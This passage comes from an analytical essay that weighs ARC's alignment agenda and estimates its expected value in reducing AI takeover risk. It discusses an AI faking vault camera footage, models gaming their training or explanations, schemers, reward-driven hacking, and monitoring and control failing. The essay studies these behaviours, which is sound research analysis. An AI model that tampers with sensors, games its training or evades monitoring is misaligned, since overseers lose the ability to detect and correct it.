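For sensor tampering, ARC has proposed a more specific test, which relies on a half-finished fake looking inconsistent. A model predicts what the cameras would show if the AI carried out only some of its planned actions. If the plan is honest, the diamond might be lost, but all the cameras would show the same empty vault. If the plan is to fake the footage, one camera might show a diamond while another shows none. Matolcsi calls this clever but notes that it fails if a robber is also tampering with the cameras. Removing half of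 an honest AI's defences would then produce the same inconsistency, and ARC had no fix for that. Winer's 2026 plan lists anomaly detection as optional, so most of the expected benefit now depends on low probability estimation.

### What explanations leave open

In 2023 a commenter complained that ARC had given little reason to want a heuristic estimator. The 2022 paper mentioned machine learning only briefly, in its final appendix, and left most of the case to "future articles". ARC called the complaint reasonable and sketched a use in which one AI searches for types of input on which another is likely to cause a catastrophe, the estimator quantifies the risk, and training lowers it. Later posts have added enough detail to answer the complaint about what the estimator is for, but ARC has not yet shown the whole process working on a trained model.

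A commenter on Christiano's August 2026 announcement doubted that any explanation of a network could reveal whether it is aligned. The commenter saw alignment as a relation between a model, the people it serves, what they meant and what happens as a result. Following an instruction to the letter can be helpful in one setting and negligent in another, and no one can tell which from the weights. Someone has to decide which differences matter, and the commenter thought this decision was most of the problem.

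The commenter is right that explanations cannot supply the goal, and Winer's plan lists "something to align to" as a separate ingredient. But preventing a takeover requires much less than capturing everything people want, and the commenter accepted that explanations could give strong assurance on narrow questions, such as whether a system hid information. Christiano did not reply to the comment, but his answer to a different question shows how ARC might use human judgement. A developer would use the estimator to find how likely it is that "something would look horribly wrong if I investigated this incident". That estimate should jump when a model begins trying to take over, although the estimator would never report the attempt itself.

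That leaves takeovers that even a thorough investigation would not uncover. To catch those, ARC has to refer to facts that nobody observes, such as the diamond really being in the vault. Christiano hopes to define such a fact as the cause of a pattern in what people do observe. He has some ideas about why this should work but concedes they are "far from a complete story". ARC set out to solve this problem in 2021 with ELK, so it could achieve all three of its technical goals and still not answer its original question.

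Another commenter asked why a model that games its tests would not learn to game the explanations too. Christiano replied that a model can make its behaviour look right on the training inputs, whereas a mechanistic loss depends on how the model thinks and can penalise that directly. He added that ARC would check its methods against a schemer that wants a low loss. His reply is convincing if the explanation leaves out nothing important. If it has gaps, training will lower the estimate in whatever way is easiest, which may mean moving the bad behaviour into a gap. Matolcsi has the same worry about training against an estimate that is not very reliable. An incomplete explanation might be good enough to monitor a model but dangerous to train on.

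The research could also speed up AI development. One commenter argued that anyone who can find highly compressed explanations of how AI systems perform difficult tasks can probably build systems that perform them more efficiently. Christiano did not answer this argument. ARC's explanations would be unreadable and about as large as the network, so they may not help build more efficient systems in this way. But a tool that predicts a model's performance with less compute than running it would be useful to anyone training models.

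### The value of partial success

Hilton's more modest goal, a working theory of heuristic arguments for neural networks, could be useful even if the full plan fails. He compares it to a complete human-readable account of a network, which most people would expect to have many uses even if they could not list them. He and others found only one use that does not rely on empirical regularities: estimating rare catastrophes when both the inputs and the catastrophe are formally defined. They did not find this use especially compelling. Hilton's case therefore rests mostly on the expectation that understanding is generally useful, which is reasonable but hard to quantify.

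Matolcsi, who gives the full plan almost no chance, still sees a decent chance that "some neat empirical technique will fall out of the research". He compares this to sparse autoencoders, a tool for finding meaningful features in a network's activations, which came out of interpretability research. He has more hope of a useful technique coming from anomaly detection than from low probability estimation, though he would like people to try simpler ways of training against estimates of rare failures. But he thinks pursuing an unlikely plan for its by-products is only somewhat useful, and not the best way to make AI safer.

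ARC's agenda already has a few by-products. Johnston and colleagues took the idea of mechanistic anomaly detection from Christiano, and Parulekar and Liu built on ARC's test of rare outputs. Both groups made some progress using ordinary statistical methods, without any explanation in ARC's sense. People can therefore keep working on the problems ARC posed even if its theory fails, but some of the practical benefits may also not depend on the theory.

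## Working out the expected value and the doubts about it

By-products alone would be a weak reason to work at ARC. Christiano's own reason is that existing methods may stop working and few people are preparing a replacement. In August 2026 he estimated a 20–30% chance that, before AI is broadly superhuman, developers will no longer be able to use these methods to get competitive work out of an AI system without the system taking over.

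### The case for a backup plan

Christiano thinks most alignment research could fail together. Attempts to make models generalise well by adjusting their training could all fail if very capable models learn to game their training however developers set it up. Monitoring and control stop working once people cannot recognise a malicious action even when someone points it out, and even optimists expect that to happen eventually. Better detection of misalignment helps only if someone can then fix the misalignment.

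If all of this fails, he expects the effort to have gained months or years, not decades. He thinks uncontrollable AI probably would not be delayed by four years, even after dramatic evidence of danger. He also doubts that researchers would learn much by waiting to see how existing methods fail, so work on new methods can start now. In his view, a model that tries to hack into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, to earn a reward would try to take over the US government if it were capable enough.

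One commenter on the announcement could not make sense of the 20–30%, since Christiano had also written that today's models are not aligned. The commenter argued that most so-called alignment work just adds training environments that reward good behaviour. As evidence that this achieves little, the commenter said recent hacking incidents had occurred at roughly similar rates in all companies' models, even though the companies invest very different amounts in alignment. Christiano replied that he counts adjusting those environments as an existing method and gives it better odds than the commenter does. A model can be misaligned and still do useful work without taking over, so by his definition the methods have not broken down yet.

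If the commenter is right, a breakdown is much more likely than 30%, and the need for a backup plan is greater. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, takes a position between the two. In a June 2026 podcast interview, he said that AI companies' alignment plans might work, but that nobody has compelling evidence that they will keep working once AI surpasses human level.

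All this supports having some backup plan, but Christiano still has to show that it should be ARC's. He calls ARC's plan the most promising single option and thinks it is significantly more likely to work than the most similar approach, interpretability research that aims for explanations good enough to train against. He gives no number for that comparison.

### From 20% to 19.6%

Christiano expects ARC's work over the next few years to reduce takeover risk by "a couple percent", for example from 20% to 19.6%, which is 2% of the original risk. That drop of 0.4 percentage points would mean a 1 in 250 chance that ARC's work prevents a takeover.

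He does not show a calculation, but the parts he mentions fit a simple product:

relative reduction = p × s × c

Here p is the chance that ARC succeeds, s is the share of takeover risk that success would remove, and c is the share of that chance owed to ARC's work now. The last factor is there because someone else, or a later ARC, might find the same methods in time anyway. Christiano gives a number only for p, about 10%. He says that success would cut the risk "by a lot" and that working now "significantly" raises the chance of success. Setting s at 0.5 and c at 0.4 for illustration gives

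0.10 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.02

and 20% × (1 − 0.02) = 19.6%.

Other values of s and c also work if they multiply to 0.2. If success removed less than a fifth of the risk, even c = 1 would not give 2%. Christiano's total also includes some smaller benefits that he does not list, so the main plan may account for slightly less than 2%.

| Assumption | p | s | c | Relative reduction | Takeover risk afterwards |
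|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative case | 10% | 0.5 | 0.4 | 2% | 19.6% |
| Success removes less of the risk | 10% | 0.25 | 0.4 | 1% | 19.8% |
| Others would probably get there anyway | 10% | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5% | 19.9% |
| Success is much less likely | 1% | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2% | 19.96% |

The backup argument gives a reason to doubt that s is as high as 0.5. Suppose existing methods have a 25% chance of breaking down, and a takeover follows in 40% of those cases. Breakdowns then account for 10 of the 20 percentage points of risk. The other 10 come from cases where existing methods could have worked but developers used them badly. If ARC's methods help only after a breakdown, they must remove all 10 points of the breakdown risk for s to reach 0.5.

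ARC's methods might also help in the other cases, but a company that is careless with simple safety methods may be careless with complicated ones too. It would also have to pay for them, and they might double the computing cost of training. A value of 0.25 therefore seems at least as reasonable as 0.5, and it halves the benefit. The product has no term for harm, so anyone who thinks ARC's research would speed up AI development has to subtract the harm from that.

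### Whether the bet is a Pascal's mugging

In the philosophical puzzle called Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands your wallet and promises an astronomical reward for it. You think the stranger is almost certainly lying, but the stranger can always promise a reward large enough to outweigh your doubt. Anyone who decides only by multiplying probability by payoff has to hand over the wallet. Most people take this to show that something is wrong with relying on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs.

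Neither a 10% chance nor a 1 in 250 chance is tiny, since people routinely insure their homes against less likely events. Matolcsi agrees that odds of 10–20% would make ARC's project "clearly worth working on". He disagrees only about the probability, which he puts at "~0%" for the ambitious agenda. He admits that this might sound overconfident and that he is nervous about saying it, but he sticks with the number his own reasons support. With stakes this high, he writes, raising it just to be modest would "Pascal-mug" him into working at ARC.

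Some arithmetic shows why he is wary. With the illustrative values of s and c, a p of one in a million would give ARC a 1 in 25 million chance of preventing a takeover. If a takeover would kill all eight billion people, that would save 320 lives on average, which seems to justify the work of a handful of researchers. But nobody can tell by thinking about a research agenda whether its chance of success is one in a million or one in a billion, so at that level the size of the stakes decides whether to pursue it, whatever the merits of the research.

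Giving weight to a colleague's opinion, however, is different from rounding up out of modesty. If Matolcsi thought there was a one in ten chance that Christiano's 10% was right, and otherwise kept his estimate at zero, he would arrive at 1%. He has some reason to give Christiano's view weight, because he writes that he never fully understood how Christiano and Xu thought about the agenda and could not describe ARC's plans in a way that sounded right to them. Winer adds that Matolcsi published his critique before ARC developed much of what it now considers central.

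On the other hand, Matolcsi spent more than a year on a small team trying to get answers to his questions. If a capable colleague cannot get a clear account of a plan in that time, the plan may have gaps its inventors do not see. An outsider who gives weight to both sides will probably estimate a chance of success between 0% and 10%, and there is too little published evidence to narrow that range much.

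Similar disputes predate ARC's current bet. Critics of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an earlier group working on alignment theory, also suspected that its appeal rested on tiny odds and huge stakes, but its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, denied that the odds were tiny. The philosopher David Thorstad has criticised the habit of calling a probability "nontrivial" without arguing for it. Neither dispute is about ARC, but both suggest asking whether anyone has given reasons for the probability that are independent of the stakes. ARC does fairly well here because it has published results and named failures that would count against its agenda, although those results do not show that the chance of success is 10% rather than 1%.

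### What the same people could do instead

ARC's work also has to reduce risk more than whatever its researchers would otherwise do. With the illustrative values, each percentage point of p lowers takeover risk by 0.04 percentage points. If the same people could lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points elsewhere, ARC would be the better choice only if p were above 2.5%. Christiano's estimate is above that threshold, but Matolcsi's is not. The 0.1 is invented, though, and Christiano offers no comparable estimate for any other project.

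Christiano gives one of the main arguments against working at ARC. He thinks it is fairly likely that existing methods could in principle keep working up to broadly superhuman AI, but that AI takes over anyway because developers don't implement those methods well enough. ARC's research does little to prevent this kind of failure. He thinks technical people should, by default, work on making it less likely.

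Another commenter asked how Christiano could think this and still put the total risk of takeover at only 20–30%. He answered that a breakdown doesn't have to end in a takeover, because people might develop new methods in time or agree not to build AI that they can't control. His estimates are therefore consistent, but by those estimates a large part of the risk is in the cases where ARC is least useful.

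He wants the large majority of alignment work to go into scientific understanding of how AI systems behave, with "a bit of effort" on the most promising new methods. This position is easier to defend than the claim that ARC is the best place for everyone. ARC has only five full-time researchers, so it takes very few people away from other work. Even someone who puts p at 2% or 3% could reasonably want five people to try.

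The argument gets weaker as ARC grows, because Christiano's estimate covers the whole organisation and is little guide to what the next person to join would add. Divided equally among five researchers, the reduction of 0.4 percentage points in takeover risk is 0.08 points each. Suppose ARC hired five more and this raised p from 10% to 12%. Together the newcomers would reduce the risk by another 0.08 points, or 0.016 each, a fifth of the average for the first five. A new hire could add more if ARC is short of a particular skill. A mathematician deciding whether to apply needs to know how much one more person would add, which ARC has not estimated.

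Christiano also argues that if every safety project with similar resources were equally promising, some would succeed and total risk would fall substantially. Fifty independent projects that each removed 2% of the remaining risk would cut it from 20% to about 7%. This answers the objection that 0.4 points is too small to matter, but only if the projects don't all fail for the same reason, as Christiano worries research on how models generalise might. ARC's work adds to the mix because it doesn't depend on models generalising well by default.

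### Whether later AI could do the work

If AI systems will soon do alignment research better than people, ARC's work now may change little, and c would be small. Christiano expects AI to help but not to make preparation pointless. He thinks that by the time existing methods fail, people will be too busy with immediate threats to give much attention to ambitious new projects. AI systems may still produce strategic and conceptual "slop", his term for work that looks good in the short term but is not sound. Even very capable systems might not finish in a few months, because some research has to happen in sequence. And people may not be able to understand an AI's solution quickly enough to trust it.

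Recent progress has weakened part of this reply. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano himself now points to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems produced in about a month. An OpenAI model had already refuted one of ARC's conjectures. Working on precisely stated mathematical problems is therefore a poor use of ARC's human researchers' time. ARC seems to agree, since in August it was hiring someone to automate as much of its work as possible.

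AI can still raise p while it lowers c. If AI assistance doubled ARC's chance of success to 20% but halved the share of that chance owed to ARC's present work (c) from 0.4 to 0.2, their product would not change. AI systems cannot yet so easily take over deciding which mathematical question to ask. ARC still lacks a good definition of "mechanistic". Finding one would let people hand the rest of the problem to AI, so it may be the most useful thing ARC's researchers can do now.

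The part of Christiano's reply about trust has held up best. As Patel summarises their November 2026 interview, Christiano thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and the hope is that AI systems will find a solution while AI research is rapidly speeding up. People would then have to judge a safety method proposed by systems that they do not yet know how to align. An agreed standard for what counts as an explanation would let them check the proposal without trusting the system that wrote it. ARC can do this today for common behaviour, where anyone can compare an estimate with many sample runs, but sampling cannot provide that comparison for the very rare catastrophes that matter most.

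### What a shorter deadline changes

In November 2026 Christiano told Patel there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year at closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly more than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. He had joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September but was speaking as a private citizen.

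Christiano's forecast is uncertain, and others disagree with it. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that fully automating AI research could easily take anywhere from several months to several years. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo gives more than 50%.

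A shorter deadline lowers p, because ARC has to succeed before broadly superhuman AI arrives. Suppose ARC has no chance of finishing within a year and a 10% chance if it has longer. If there is a one-third chance that superintelligence arrives within that year, p falls to 6.7%, and the illustrative calculation gives a takeover risk of about 19.7% instead of 19.6%. To keep p at 10%, ARC would need a 15% chance of success when it has more than a year. Christiano's August figure already included this deadline, so he may have allowed for some of the effect.

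The share of risk that ARC can remove falls too, because ARC cannot prevent a takeover that happens before its methods are ready. However, a higher total risk makes removing any given share of it more valuable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, paraphrases Christiano as giving a 50% chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can. Removing 2% of that risk would lower it by one percentage point, but only if ARC finishes in time.

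A slowdown would therefore make ARC's work more valuable. Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, which he thinks would take at least a few months and possibly six to twelve. ARC could use the pause for its research. He does not seem to see a slowdown and ARC's work as competing priorities, since he took the board seat about a month after making ARC his main focus for six months.

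The prospect of an early answer also shortens the time ARC can expect to spend on the agenda. Suppose ARC plans to work for three years and, if the agenda is going to fail, has an even chance of finding out after one. With p at 10%, there is a 45% chance that the researchers can stop two years early, so the project takes 2.1 years on average, almost a third less than planned. But if superintelligence may be a year away, people who learn in August 2027 that the agenda has failed might have little time left to do anything else, so an answer in February would be worth much more to them.
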